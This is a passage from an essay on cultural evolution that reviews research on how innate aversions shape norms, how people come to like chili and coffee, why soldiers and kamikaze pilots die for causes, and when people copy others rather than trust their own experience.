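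So the innate response slows learning and causes errors, but it does not set a fixed limit on what people can learn to do. Its effect is largest when people are new to a task and have to work out the rule from their own results.

### Which lessons people pass on

If some lessons are easier to learn, they should also spread more easily from person to person. Even a weak bias in learning could then shape a culture, as it does in the models of iterated learning.

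In 2012 Clark Barrett and James Broesch used pictures to teach children in Los Angeles and in Shuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon about animals they did not know. The children heard each animal's name, what it ate and whether it was dangerous. A week later, both groups remembered the danger better than the name or the diet. Diet is a fairer comparison than name, because the children only had to remember whether the animal ate meat or plants, while recalling a strange word is harder than answering yes or no. City children rarely need to know which animals are dangerous, so they are less likely to have learned from experience to pay attention to it.

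The philosopher Shaun Nichols looked for a similar bias in norms. In a 2002 paper, he took rules from a book of manners for boys that Erasmus published in 1530 and had people judge which rules forbid something disgusting and which are still part of good manners. The rules against disgusting acts, such as those involving spit or mucus, were more likely to have survived. Nichols concluded that a norm is more likely to last if it forbids something people already find upsetting.

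But norms can also create disgust. Many Jews and Muslims who grow up with a ban on pork find the idea of eating it revolting, and they presumably learned that reaction. People today may likewise find an act disgusting partly because the rule against it survived. This objection is weaker for bodily fluids, which disgust people in very different societies, than for table manners in general.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the starting material. Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg showed in 2001 that people were more willing to pass on an urban legend when its details were more disgusting. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas (2014) found that disgusting versions also had an advantage when people chose what to read and when they retold a story from memory. In 2017 Keely Bebbington and colleagues ran 92 chains of four people, each of whom retold the previous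 person's version of a story. Unpleasant events survived better than pleasant ones, and people tended to turn ambiguous events into bad ones.

These experiments used stories, though, and someone can enjoy retelling a revolting story without adopting any rule. Bad news doesn't always spread more than good news, either. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman found in 2012 that New York Times readers were more likely to email positive articles than negative ones, especially ones that inspired awe. The evidence that emotion helps norms last therefore depends heavily on historical comparisons like Nichols's.

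### Norms that spread without an innate advantage

Many norms, such as driving on the right, have no innate preference behind them. Swedes had driven on the left for generations, and in a 1955 referendum 83% voted to keep doing so. The government changed the rule anyway, and the whole country switched on 3 September 1967. Drivers needed no emotional reason to comply, because anyone who kept to the left risked a head-on collision.

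Other customs spread even though an innate response opposes them, as with the taste for chili. So a norm being common isn't enough to show that an innate bias favors it, and a norm without such a bias won't necessarily fail. Laws, schooling and the disadvantages of not conforming can all make up for the lack of a bias. The bias matters more when these supports are weak, for instance when people hear a rule once and have to remember it, or when nobody corrects those who forget.

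## Telling a changed liking from a suppressed dislike: chili, coffee and other aversive tastes

Chili hurts nearly everyone who tries it for the first time, yet *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (Rozin, Guillot and colleagues, 2013) estimates that well over two billion adults enjoy the burn. A person who has come to like chili looks the same at the dinner table as one who still dislikes it and puts up with it for the sake of company. Custom has converted the first person's innate aversion into a liking. It has only suppressed the second person's aversion, much as the Ramadan fast stops people drinking without ending their thirst.

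### Why chili burns and coffee tastes bitter

The burn of chili is not a taste. It comes from capsaicin, which activates TRPV1, a receptor on nerve endings in the mouth and all over the body. The same receptor responds to heat, and its signals travel along a pain pathway, as Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022), in *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*, explain. So a mouthful of chili feels like a mouthful of scalding soup, although it does no comparable damage. The plant's own use for capsaicin seems to be warding off fungi, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Do Some Humans Love Chili Peppers?*

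Bitterness, by contrast, is a taste, and newborn babies already grimace at it. It can be a sign of poison, but coffee isn't poisonous in ordinary amounts.

### Chili in a Mexican village

The psychologist Paul Rozin spent a month in a village of about 1,500 people near Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, to find out how children come to like chili despite its burn. He and Deborah Schiller also ran interviews and tasting tests with 395 people in Mexico and the United States. In *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (1980), they concluded that gradually increasing amounts of chili in food seem to be enough to produce a liking for it. Mexican parents started their children on very little, and the children's liking rose between the ages of two or three and eight or nine. Rozin recalls in WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015) that everyone in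 the village over four or five loved chili, but in the study 88% of the Mexicans, aged 4 to 56, liked it, compared with 68% of the Americans, aged 17 to 25.

Nobody seems to have forced the children to eat chili. *Chile (Capsicum spp.) as Food-Medicine Continuum in Multiethnic Mexico* describes how Mexican families often put raw chili or a sauce on the table, and each person adds as much as they like. But 77% of the Mexican mothers believed that friends or siblings pressured children to eat it.

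What people said and chose is better evidence of a real liking. Rozin and Schiller report that chili eaters still feel the irritation and like it, though the same sensation puts other people off. Some villagers said they craved chili if they went too long without it. When chili eaters tasted a series of increasingly hot crackers, many liked the one just below the level they found unpleasant best. People who disliked the burn and ate chili only to fit in should have preferred the mildest cracker. Some men may have exaggerated their liking, since Uçuk and Spence (2026), in *Spicy Personality*, mention that chili eating in Mexico is associated with machismo. That would not explain why women and small children like it too.

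### Rats, dogs and two chimpanzees

The village dogs and pigs also ate chili every day, because they lived on leftovers. Rozin offered a few of them a choice between a plain cheese cracker and one with chili sauce, and none preferred the chili. In the laboratory, he gave some rats chili from birth and gradually added it to the food of others. Both groups still preferred bland food, according to FoodNavigator's *The thrill of the taste* (2016).

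A few animals that live closely with people are exceptions. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) quotes a 1983 study by Rozin and Keith Kennel, in which a caretaker offered two chimpanzees increasingly spicy crackers. Both came to prefer the spicy crackers to plain ones. The preference was stable over months and extended to a different spicy cracker. Rozin and Kennel also reported a few American pets that had come to like irritating tastes. So Uçuk and Spence go slightly too far when they write that only humans choose to eat things that may cause them pain.

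Results from two chimpanzees aren't enough to show that the village dogs would have come to like chili if a friendly person had shared it with them, especially without other chimpanzees that got the same crackers from a machine. Chimpanzees are also much more closely related to us than dogs are, and these two were introduced to chili more gently than the dogs, which got it in leftovers. Still, company can change an animal's preferences when exposure alone does not. Galef's *Enduring social enhancement of rats' preferences for the palatable and the piquant* reports that rats preferred one of two diets for more than a month after eight half-hour sessions with another rat that had eaten it. Exposure to the diet alone did not have this effect. Neither diet in that comparison was aversive, though, so the rats had no dislike to overcome.

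### How a person might come to like the burn

Researchers have suggested four main explanations, which make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Liking grows only as the burn fades, and stops at indifference |
| Pairing with calories or a drug such as caffeine | People come to like a flavour only if the calories or the drug come with it |
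| Social approval | People come to like what others around them enjoy, more than if they meet it alone |
| Benign masochism, the pleasure of a threat known to be safe | People like a burn close to the most they can stand, and stop liking it if they think it is dangerous |

Regular chili eaters often feel less burn. In one study that Siebert and colleagues review, 32 Americans rated the burn of capsaicin, and the average was 5.8 among those who ate chili and 15.0 among those who didn't. Other studies found no such difference. Desensitisation could explain why people no longer mind chili but not why they miss it, because it only reduces the burn. In another of the reviewed studies, 40 Americans rated crackers with different amounts of chili, and the burn made the flavour more pleasant. Only a weak burn had this effect for people who liked chili slightly, but the more people liked chili, the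 stronger the burn that improved the flavour.

Both processes may occur, in different people. Spinelli, De Toffoli and colleagues tested 1,146 Italians in *Personality traits and gender influence liking and choice of food pungency*. Some personality traits associated with liking spicy food were also associated with feeling a weaker burn, while others were associated only with the liking.

The village animals had eaten chili with their food for as long as they had lived there, which counts against the idea that calories are enough to create a liking for it. Babies may be different. *Introducing hard to like foods to infants and toddlers* reports that babies who drink a bitter formula made from broken-down proteins come to accept it more readily, with effects that last into the preschool years. A wish to impress others can hardly explain this. But the formula also feeds them, so we can't tell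 whether they get used to the taste or learn to associate it with being full.

Caffeine is probably part of why people come to like coffee. In 1998 Martin Yeomans and colleagues gave caffeine users an unfamiliar fruit tea, with or without caffeine. People came to like the tea more if it contained caffeine, but only when they had been deprived of caffeine beforehand. That explains how a person could start to like a bitter drink, but they may later come to want the taste for its own sake.

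In a 1994 study, Rozin and Willa Michener gave people who craved chocolate either chocolate or cocoa capsules, which contain its stimulants but don't provide the taste. Cocoa capsules reduced the craving by 16 points out of 100, and starch capsules by 19. White chocolate, which has the fat and sugar but hardly any of the stimulants, reduced it by 42, and milk chocolate by 62. So people mostly wanted the experience of eating chocolate, whatever had first made them like it. One could test coffee drinkers the same way, by giving them caffeine capsules and seeing whether they still want a cup.

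Social approval affects what children eat. In *Mere social knowledge impacts children's consumption and categorization of foods* (DeJesus, 2017), children ate more of a food if they heard that it was popular, and were more likely to call it sweet when the taste was ambiguous. A 1980 experiment by Leann Birch comes closer to showing a change in liking. She seated preschool children at lunch with others who preferred a different vegetable. Within four days, many of them were choosing the vegetable they had liked less, and they also ranked it higher when Birch later tested them without the other children. This was a smaller change than the one in Mexico, because vegetables don't burn the mouth as chili does.

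Rozin himself suggests that the enjoyment is benign masochism. Chili sets off the body's defences without doing harm, and people may enjoy knowing this, as they do on a roller coaster. In his survey, 43% of people who liked the burn agreed that their favourite level was about the highest they could stand. The theory also fits the observation that nobody seems to enjoy nausea, which usually means that something really is wrong, and people learn from it to avoid a food.

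But 43% is less than half, so many people who like chili are content with a burn well within their limits. Personality evidence is also mixed. *Personality factors predict spicy food liking and intake* (Byrnes and Hayes, 2013) found that people who seek out intense experiences eat chili more often, whereas Rozin and colleagues found that liking for the burn was only weakly related to thrill seeking. It also seems unlikely that a chimpanzee would enjoy the thought that a cracker is not really dangerous. A direct test would be to let people believe for a few minutes that a familiar sauce might be harmful, and see whether they still enjoyed it. After decades of work on the subject, Rozin said in his WGBH interview that he did not know how the aversion turns into a liking.

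### What genes contribute

Twin studies suggest that genes partly explain why people in the same country differ in their liking for spicy food. In a Finnish study of 331 people that Siebert and colleagues review, genes accounted for between 18% and 58% of the variation, depending on the measure. In an older American study, the preferred spiciness of food had a correlation of 0.44 between identical twins and −0.08 between fraternal twins. Fraternal twins usually grow up eating the same meals, so their parents' cooking apparently did little to make them alike, although the sample was small.

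Neither result means that Mexicans eat more chili than Finns because of their genes. If all the children in a village grow up with chili, upbringing can't explain much of the difference between them, so the genetic share will look large even though the custom is learned.

Genes can also make a taste stronger without making people avoid it. In 2018 Jue-Sheng Ong and colleagues used genetic data on more than 400,000 British adults and found that those with greater inherited sensitivity to the bitterness of caffeine drank slightly more coffee. If coffee drinkers were merely putting up with the bitterness, these people should drink less. They may have learned to recognise that taste as a sign of caffeine. People more sensitive to the bitterness of quinine drank less coffee, so coffee drinkers don't welcome every kind of bitterness.

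### Whether chili spread because it kills microbes

Climate may explain why some countries took to spicy food and others didn't. In 1998 Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman proposed that spices spread in hot climates because they kill the microbes that grow in food there. They analysed more than 4,000 recipes from 36 countries and found that hotter places used more antimicrobial spices, according to *A bite of "masochism"* (Fu, Deng and colleagues, 2018). If Billing and Sherman are right, eating chili goes against an innate aversion but raises genetic fitness.

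Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on a larger collection of recipes in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation*. The collection had more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines, according to ANU's *Spicy perfection isn't to prevent infection*. The study confirmed that hotter countries have spicier food, but found little evidence that protection against infection is the reason. Neighbouring countries share recipes and often inherit them from the same ancestors, so they are not independent cases.

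An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 36 countries belong to four families of nine, and each family has its own cuisine. Two families are in hot places and two in cold ones, and two cuisines are spicy. If both spicy cuisines happen to be in the hot places, all 18 hot countries have spicy food and none of the cold ones do. If the 36 countries were independent, the probability of this match by chance would be about one in nine billion. But only the four cuisines are independent, so the probability is one in six.

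After adjusting for location and ancestry, Bromham and colleagues still found spicier food where foodborne illness was more common. However, they point out in New Food's *Myth Breakers* that these regions have poor outcomes for many reasons. Spice use is also associated with fatal road accidents, which chili does not affect. Spices may still have prevented some infections, but where people use them is not good evidence that they spread for that reason.

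### Checking whether an aversion has been converted

The most useful evidence is what people choose when they are alone and have an equally good alternative. Someone who eats chili only to please their in-laws will order something mild when eating alone. A patient may take a bitter medicine every day for years, with no one watching, and still switch to a tasteless pill at the first opportunity. By contrast, few coffee drinkers would be pleased with tasteless coffee.

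It also helps to let people choose the amount. A person who is hiding a dislike will take as little as they can, whereas many of Rozin and Schiller's chili eaters preferred crackers that were nearly too hot for them. We also need to know whether people still feel the sensation. If they don't, the aversion may have faded because there was nothing left to dislike.

Someone whose liking has changed should still enjoy the behaviour in private, not just keep doing it. A devout Muslim may fast alone at home and still be thirsty. Chili is easier to judge, since hardly anyone thinks it wrong to leave the sauce on the table. Smokers also smoke alone, but some do so mainly to relieve withdrawal, so with addictive substances we have to separate the drug's effect from the taste, as the cocoa capsules did.

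By these standards, chili eaters have usually turned their dislike into a liking. But their children don't inherit the liking. People in Mexico have eaten chili for about 9,000 years, and children there still have to learn to like it.

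## Explaining why people die for a cause: martyrs, kamikaze pilots and soldiers

Someone who dies for a cause gives up far more than someone who learns to tolerate chili, and nobody can ask them afterwards whether they were still afraid. Some martyrs and soldiers could have saved themselves and chose not to. Others would probably have died whatever they did, or faced execution if they refused, so their deaths are much weaker evidence that a norm overrode the drive to survive.

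### Counting those who refused and those who could have lived

In the year 250 the Roman emperor Decius ordered everyone in the empire to sacrifice to the gods. Christians who refused risked prison, torture and death. Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, complained that most of his congregation gave in and that others bought certificates saying they had sacrificed. The martyrs are a clear case of a norm overriding the drive to survive, because a small ritual would have saved them. But they were a minority, so a history that mentions only them makes the norm look much stronger than it was.

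Just over two million men served in the Union army during the American Civil War, and about one in six died, mostly of disease. About 200,000 deserted, although the army executed only 147 men for it, so roughly nine in ten stayed. This doesn't mean that nine in ten would have accepted certain death. *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) describes a battle for the Iraqi village of Kudilah in which some 90 Islamic State fighters faced several hundred opponents. More than half of the 90 died, but only a dozen or so of them were suicide attackers.

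We also need to know how likely people were to die anyway. What they give up by obeying is:

extra risk = chance of dying if they obey − chance of dying if they refuse

A Christian who could have sacrificed to the gods and gone home took on nearly all of the risk of death by refusing. If a soldier who already has an 80% chance of dying agrees to a mission that will certainly kill him, he adds 20 percentage points to his risk. If officers shoot everyone who refuses, obeying adds no risk and doesn't override the drive to survive.

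### How Japanese officers obtained volunteers

In October 1944 the Japanese navy began sending pilots to crash planes carrying bombs into Allied ships, and the army soon did the same. English speakers call these pilots kamikaze, and the Japanese called all such missions special attacks. *Last Writings of Japan's Special Attack Corps Members* (Gordon, 2020) gives a total of 5,843 deaths, 3,813 of them in aerial attacks on ships. The total overstates how many men chose to die, since it includes maintenance workers and other motorboat squadron staff who died when American troops invaded their islands. World War II Database's *Japanese Special Attack Aircraft Sorties During the Okinawa Campaign* lists 1,465 suicide sorties in ten mass attacks, falling from 355 in the first to 45 in the last.

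There seems to be no count of how many men were asked to volunteer, so we can't calculate a rate of refusal. Such a rate would also be hard to interpret because of how officers asked. According to the anthropologist Ohnuki-Tierney's *Kamikaze Diaries*, officers usually gathered a whole unit in a hall, lectured it on patriotism and told volunteers to step forward. Sometimes they told those who did not want to volunteer to step forward instead. Some officers blindfolded the men and had them raise their hands, but everyone could hear uniforms rustling. Kuroda Kenjirō decided not to volunteer, then found his name on the list because his superior had reported that the whole unit was willing. Other men who refused could expect to be posted to a front where they were almost certain to die.

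Ohnuki-Tierney writes that no officer from the military academies volunteered when the attacks began. But Kamikaze Images' *Kamikaze Diaries*, a critical review of her book, puts the number of academy graduates who died in special attacks at about 340. Both statements could be true, since those men may have volunteered later or gone under orders.

The planes could return, however, although she says they had no means of doing so. Gordon points out that pilots could land normally if they met bad weather, had engine trouble or found no enemy. The first navy squadron came back four times before it attacked. So a reluctant pilot might avoid an attack by turning back, though doing this often was dangerous. Ohnuki-Tierney mentions a university graduate who kept returning without finding a target, and whose own side shot him after the ninth time.

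Conventional missions were also very dangerous. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, the Japanese navy lost 395 of the 430 aircraft it sent on them. A pilot who expected similar odds gave up only about a one in twelve chance of surviving by agreeing to a suicide attack. This example overstates the usual risk, because losses in that battle were exceptionally high and a crew can survive the loss of its plane. But some student pilots reasoned that if they were likely to die anyway, they might as well die as heroes. Most airmen still flew other kinds of missions. The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* estimates that only 35% of the planes its ships fired on in April 1945 were suicide planes.

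### What the pilots wrote

Ohnuki-Tierney studied the diaries of university students whom the government had drafted early. Most became less patriotic during training, when officers beat them daily. Hayashi Ichizō wrote, "I cannot say that the wish to die for the emperor is genuine". Yet he wrote to his mother that he was happy to go. He may have wanted to comfort her, or felt differently on different days. In a May 1945 questionnaire, a third of the men in one army suicide unit were still undecided about the mission.

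The seven diarists in her book were unusual. Only three were kamikaze pilots, and they did much of their writing before they joined a suicide unit. Gordon calculates that former college students made up about a quarter of the airmen who died in special attacks, while 63% were enlisted men. The diaries are good evidence that some pilots went unwillingly, but they don't show how many did.

Gordon read the last writings of 392 men who died in special attacks and found almost uniform support for the mission. This evidence is biased in the other direction, because officers censored most letters. A schoolgirl who worked at one air base did recall smuggling some out. The sample also leaves out everyone who refused, turned back for good or survived the war.

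Political scientists Orbell and Morikawa (2011), in *An Evolutionary Account of Suicide Attacks*, partly avoid the problem of censorship by comparing two groups of servicemen who both wrote under it. Gordon reproduces their figures for how many mentioned each theme:

| Theme | 661 kamikaze pilots | 402 other servicemen who died |
|---|---|---|
| An honourable or beautiful death | 78.8% | 60.0% |
| Dying for the country, emperor or home town | 49.2% | 35.8% |
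| Love of family or duty to parents | 33.7% | 31.3% |
| Religion | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| Own contribution critical to the war | 26.9% | 0.5% |

Orbell and Morikawa propose that all humans have an evolved mental rule that makes heroic sacrifice likely in certain circumstances. They think the writings fit this, because the pilots knew Japan was losing and believed their deaths could help and would be honourable. The table's largest difference is indeed in how much the men thought depended on them.

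However, newspapers and officers were telling the pilots exactly that, so a man who believed them could have written the same words without any evolved rule for sacrifice. Most of the pilots also died late in the war, when Japan was in more danger. The pilots' belief was mostly mistaken. Gordon's figures come to one ship sunk for about every 81 airmen who died, so an individual pilot could do very little to protect his relatives. If there is such a rule, it presumably evolved in small groups where one man's death could save many of his kin. To test for the rule, researchers would have to find people in the same circumstances who had not heard the propaganda.

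Hatred seems to have contributed little to the student pilots' willingness to die. In *Japan's Kamikaze Pilots and Contemporary Suicide Bombers*, Tanaka found almost no hatred in their writings, perhaps because they had never been in combat.

### Identity fusion

Psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez began to develop the theory of identity fusion after the terrorist attacks in New York in 2001 and Madrid in 2004 (Gómez, 2020, *Recent advances, misconceptions*). Identity fusion is a visceral feeling of being one with a group, so that a threat to the group feels like a threat to oneself. *When group membership gets personal* (Swann, Jetten and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes fusion with people one knows, such as a family, from fusion with a large group, such as a nation, whose members one treats like people one knows.

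In the simplest measure of fusion, people choose from pictures in which a small circle, representing the self, overlaps to different degrees with a large circle representing the group. Those who choose complete overlap count as fused. On a questionnaire, people instead rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am one with my group." Researchers then usually ask how willing people are to fight or die for the group.

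Varmann, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations*, pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants. Fusion had a correlation of 0.50 with extreme support for the group, or 0.46 after a correction for selective publication, compared with 0.37 for ordinary identification with a group. Fusion accounts for about a quarter of the variation in what people say they would do. Its advantage over identification was absent in unpublished studies, but was more robust in studies that measured both.

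Some of the correlation may come from the wording. The questionnaire includes a statement about doing more for the group than other members would, which is close to what the researchers are trying to predict. The questionnaire had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the circles. Someone who simply approves of violence might also say they would fight and die for a group. *When the target matters* (Feigin, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility.

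The more serious problem is that most studies asked people once, in safety, about something they would probably never have to do. An exception is a 2014 study by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, who thinks that shared suffering produces fusion. His team surveyed 179 Libyan rebels and made them choose the group they felt most fused with. Of those who had fought at the front, 45% chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those who had provided support. The study concerns what people actually did, but the fighters may have become fused with their battalions by fighting alongside them.

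### Sacred values on the Iraqi front

Whitehouse's study didn't cover the cause the rebels were fighting for. *For Cause and Comrade* (Atran, Sheikh and Gómez, 2014) argues that people are most willing to die when they are devoted both to their comrades and to a sacred value, and calls such people devoted actors. A value is sacred to someone who refuses to trade it for money or any other material benefit. Religious law and democracy can both be sacred values.

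In early 2016 Gómez and Atran's team interviewed 56 men who had fought the Islamic State at Kudilah: 19 Kurdish Peshmerga, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. Each man moved a circle representing himself towards either a group he was fused with or a value he held sacred. Of the men, 59% chose a value over their family at least once. In an online study in Spain, more than 77% of participants chose their family.

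The researchers also asked the fighters whether they would do five things for a value: die, let their family suffer, carry out a suicide attack, kill civilians, and torture women and children. They counted each yes as one point. The Peshmerga averaged 2.56, the army Kurds 1.82 and the militiamen 1.70. Men who put a value above their family scored higher, as did those who thought their own side was much stronger in spirit than the enemy. A difference in weapons and numbers did not reliably predict the score.

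This scale is a poor measure of willingness to die. A man who would give his life but never hurt a civilian could score lower than one who would do everything except die. The team did compare the men's answers with their actions, using wounds as evidence, and the 29 of the 56 men who had been wounded scored higher. But a man can be wounded without having chosen to put himself in danger, and being wounded may itself have made him more committed.

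All 56 men also counted as devoted actors, so the study can only show how devoted fighters differ from each other, not whether devotion makes people fight. A better test would measure values and fusion before a battle, then record who stayed, who fled and who volunteered for the worst tasks.

Scimex's *What makes a 'true believer' more likely to become an extremist?* describes a later study of Americans who cared about gun rights or abortion rights. Fusion with the cause itself predicted their willingness to fight and die better than holding the cause sacred did. If this is right, a cause can motivate people in much the same way as a group can, and the two parts of the devoted actor theory may be less separate than they look.

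### Kinship, comrades, rewards and punishment

Qirko argues that armed groups, like celibate orders, imitate a family so that recruits make sacrifices for strangers. Some evidence links fusion to kinship. In a study that Varmann and colleagues describe, identical twins were more fused than fraternal twins, and more willing to sacrifice themselves for each other. But Varmann and colleagues also describe foreign volunteers who felt more fused with the Kurds than with their own ethnic groups, so people can fuse with a group whose members don't look or speak like their relatives. Ordinary armies imitate families too, so imitation alone can't explain why only some organisations produce suicide attackers.

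Loyalty to comrades is the explanation best supported by evidence of how people behave. In 2003 economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied desertion in the Union army and found that men were more likely to stay if the others in their company were similar to them in age, occupation and origin. This similarity mattered more than ideology. Many kamikaze pilots likewise wrote that they could not bear to save themselves while their friends died. Loyalty explains lone attackers less well, although they may have spent months with the people who sent them.

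Real families matter too. Successful kamikaze pilots were promoted two ranks after death and praised in the newspapers, and some organisations that recruit suicide bombers reward their relatives. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found in 2015 that Palestinian suicide attacks fell for a time after Israel demolished attackers' family homes, but rose after demolitions unrelated to anything the owners had done. This suggests that at least some potential attackers cared what would happen to their relatives. It doesn't show that they would have died for a reward, and a posthumous promotion could matter to the pilot himself only if he wanted the honour before he died.

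Belief in an afterlife could make death easier to accept, but it does not seem to be the main reason people die for a cause. The kamikaze pilots mentioned religion no more often than other servicemen, and the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which calls itself secular, held out against the Islamic State in 2014 when others gave way. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues reported in 2009 that Palestinians who attended a mosque more often were more likely to support suicide attacks, but those who prayed more often were not. If the promise of paradise were the main influence, private prayer should have predicted support too. Shared worship may increase support partly by binding people to each other. However, these surveys measured only support, and the few people who carry out attacks may be different.

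Fear of punishment explains much of the obedience in the Japanese forces, where an officer could shoot a disobedient man on the spot and soldiers feared that their relatives would suffer too. But armies can keep most of their men without such severity. In the Second World War, Germany executed about 15,000 soldiers for desertion and the United States executed one, yet most soldiers in both armies stayed. However, neither army regularly ordered men to certain death.

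Once a kamikaze pilot was in the air, no officer could make him complete the dive. Ohnuki-Tierney writes that some tried to land on the water near the shore instead. We can't tell from the official count how many did, because the services recorded every pilot who took off on a mission and died as a special-attack death, even if he crashed before he found a ship.

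## Testing whether people trust their own experience or other people

A kamikaze pilot could not check what his officers told him about the effect of his attack. People can usually compare what they are told with their own experience, and experimenters have often tested which they trust when the two disagree. The results seem to conflict. In dozens of experiments, people neglect useful information from others and rely on their own evidence. In other experiments, they keep following advice long after their own results should have changed their minds.

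### Growing crops on a computer

In the usual design, people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs vary by chance, and can look at what others chose or earned. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, had 163 students in California choose between wheat and potatoes for 60 seasons, and paid them more for larger harvests. One crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10. Every 15 seasons the students moved to a new farm, where the better crop might be different. They played in anonymous groups of four to seven. From the second season on each farm, they could look at what every member of their group had just planted and how much it yielded, at no cost.

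On two of the farms, yields varied so little that comparing one harvest of each crop would identify the better one more than 99% of the time. On the other two, the same comparison would be right about 86% of the time.

Most of the students' improvement came between the first and second seasons, when their neighbours' results first appeared. McElreath and colleagues compared five mathematical models of how the students chose crops. In the model that fitted best by far, information from the group carried about a third of the weight in each decision. Students used this information to favour whichever crop had clearly done better on average. If the yields were similar, they favoured the more common crop, somewhat more strongly than its share of the group would suggest. For example, when three neighbours had planted potatoes and one had planted wheat, this part of the model gave potatoes a 90%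 probability instead of 75%.

A third may be too little, since even in the smallest group the neighbours together produced three times as many new harvests each season as the student. But the students also remembered their own earlier harvests. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning* (McElreath, Lubell and colleagues, 2005), participants saw only what others had planted, not what it had yielded, and they improved much more slowly.

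### Following others too seldom

Economists have studied the same conflict with a guessing game. One urn holds twice as many red balls as blue, and another holds twice as many blue as red. The experimenter secretly picks an urn. Each player in turn draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and announces which urn they think it is. Suppose the first two players say the red urn and the third draws a blue ball. If the first two reported what they drew, each of their guesses doubles the odds of the red urn and the blue ball halves them. The odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or two to one, in favor of the red urn, so the third player should say red despite drawing blue.

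*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments that used games of this kind. The average player went against their own ball only when the odds that it was misleading were greater than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. So the third player in the example would be undecided. When following others was the better choice, players failed to do so more than half the time.

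Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that Weizsäcker had overstated players' reluctance to follow others. He had estimated from the results how reliable the balls were, but the players knew the true proportions. His method also made simulated players look reluctant to follow others, even though they judged the odds correctly and only sometimes slipped. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then used the true proportions to analyse 30,683 decisions, most of them from the same experiments. Players made the better choice 60% of the time when it meant following others, compared with 44% by Weizsäcker's method, and 92% of the time when it meant trusting their own ball. They dropped their own evidence once it had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% by his method.

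In situations where players should have followed others, they earned 87% of what they would have earned by always making the better choice. This is less impressive than it sounds, because tossing a coin would earn 75% of that maximum if the better choice is right two-thirds of the time.

The same reluctance appears in simpler tasks. In one type, people guess a number, such as the height of Mount Everest, then hear a stranger's guess and can revise their own. Someone who changes their answer from 8,000 metres to 8,300 after hearing 9,000 has moved 30% of the way. Unless they know that one of them is better informed, they should move halfway. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) lists 40 experiments of this type, and in all of them people moved less than halfway in at least one condition. Across this and four other types of task, the paper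 reports 45 studies in which people used information from others too little and four in which they used it too much. In one experiment, 20 out of 55 participants always refused to see what others had chosen, although it was free and would have helped them.

People are particularly reluctant to copy others when it means giving up feedback on their own attempts. In *An experimental comparison of human social learning strategies* (Mesoudi, 2011), people designed arrowheads on a computer for simulated hunts. Copying successful hunters worked well, but participants did it less than they should have. Morin and colleagues write that in several experiments of this kind, people preferred seeing how their own arrowhead had performed to seeing other people's designs, which would have been more useful.

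### Why people hold back

General stubbornness can't explain this, because people in these experiments adjust well to new evidence of their own. Participants also gave too much weight to a stranger's estimate when the experimenter told them it was their own earlier answer, which counts against the suggestion that people favor their own opinion because they know the reasons for it but not for anyone else's. They might hold back from copying because it becomes less useful when too many others do it, as in Rogers' model, but in most of these experiments the others were copying too little.

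That leaves distrust and enjoyment as possible explanations. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026) tested distrust with 240 British adults. Some tried two crops themselves. The others learned about the same crops by choosing which of two players to copy and seeing what that player earned. Everyone then chose 20 times between the crop they thought was better and a guaranteed payment. If people distrust what they learn from others, those who had copied should have taken the guaranteed payment more often, but the two groups did not clearly differ.

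The study can't rule out moderate distrust. For one of the two groups that copied, the data are consistent with anything from 39% lower odds of taking the risk to 51% higher. The other players were also only names on a screen, so participants may hardly have thought of them as people. Cruz y Celis Peniche suspects that enjoyment matters more, because in earlier experiments only those who learned for themselves got to play. But people also undervalue others' guesses in the urn game, where learning for themselves just means looking at a ball, so enjoyment can't be the whole explanation either.

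### What makes people copy more

*The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on which conditions increase copying. Nearly all of the 255 participants were students at St Andrews. In two of the experiments, participants answered a question, such as whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and rated their confidence. They then saw other people's answers and could change their own. In the other two, they chose between studying the problem, which reduced their bonus, and seeing other people's answers for free.

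People copied more when they were unsure, when they knew the question was hard and when studying it was expensive. They also copied more when the others agreed with one another. In the first two experiments, the odds of switching to the majority's answer were about twelve times as high when the others were unanimous as when they were almost evenly divided. Larger groups had more influence in three of the four experiments. People also preferred to copy those with good scores.

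These habits were mostly sensible. Participants who felt unsure were more likely to be wrong, so they changed their answers when it was most likely to help. In one experiment, as their scores improved with practice, they became less interested in the answers of one or three other people, but not in those of five. Even so, participants leaned towards their own judgement, giving a majority disproportionate influence only when they were uncertain and many people opposed them.

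Poor feedback also makes copying more valuable. *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes* (Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi, 2016) compared arrowhead tasks in which a nearly correct design did nearly as well as the best one with tasks in which it did no better than a poor one. In the second kind of task, people using trial and error can't tell when they are close to the answer, so it helps to see a design that works. Seeing what fails is less useful to people. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* (2022) found that participants who saw others' successful designs did much better than those who worked alone, but those who saw only failures did not. They looked at the failures just as often, and a simple computer program could have learned from them.

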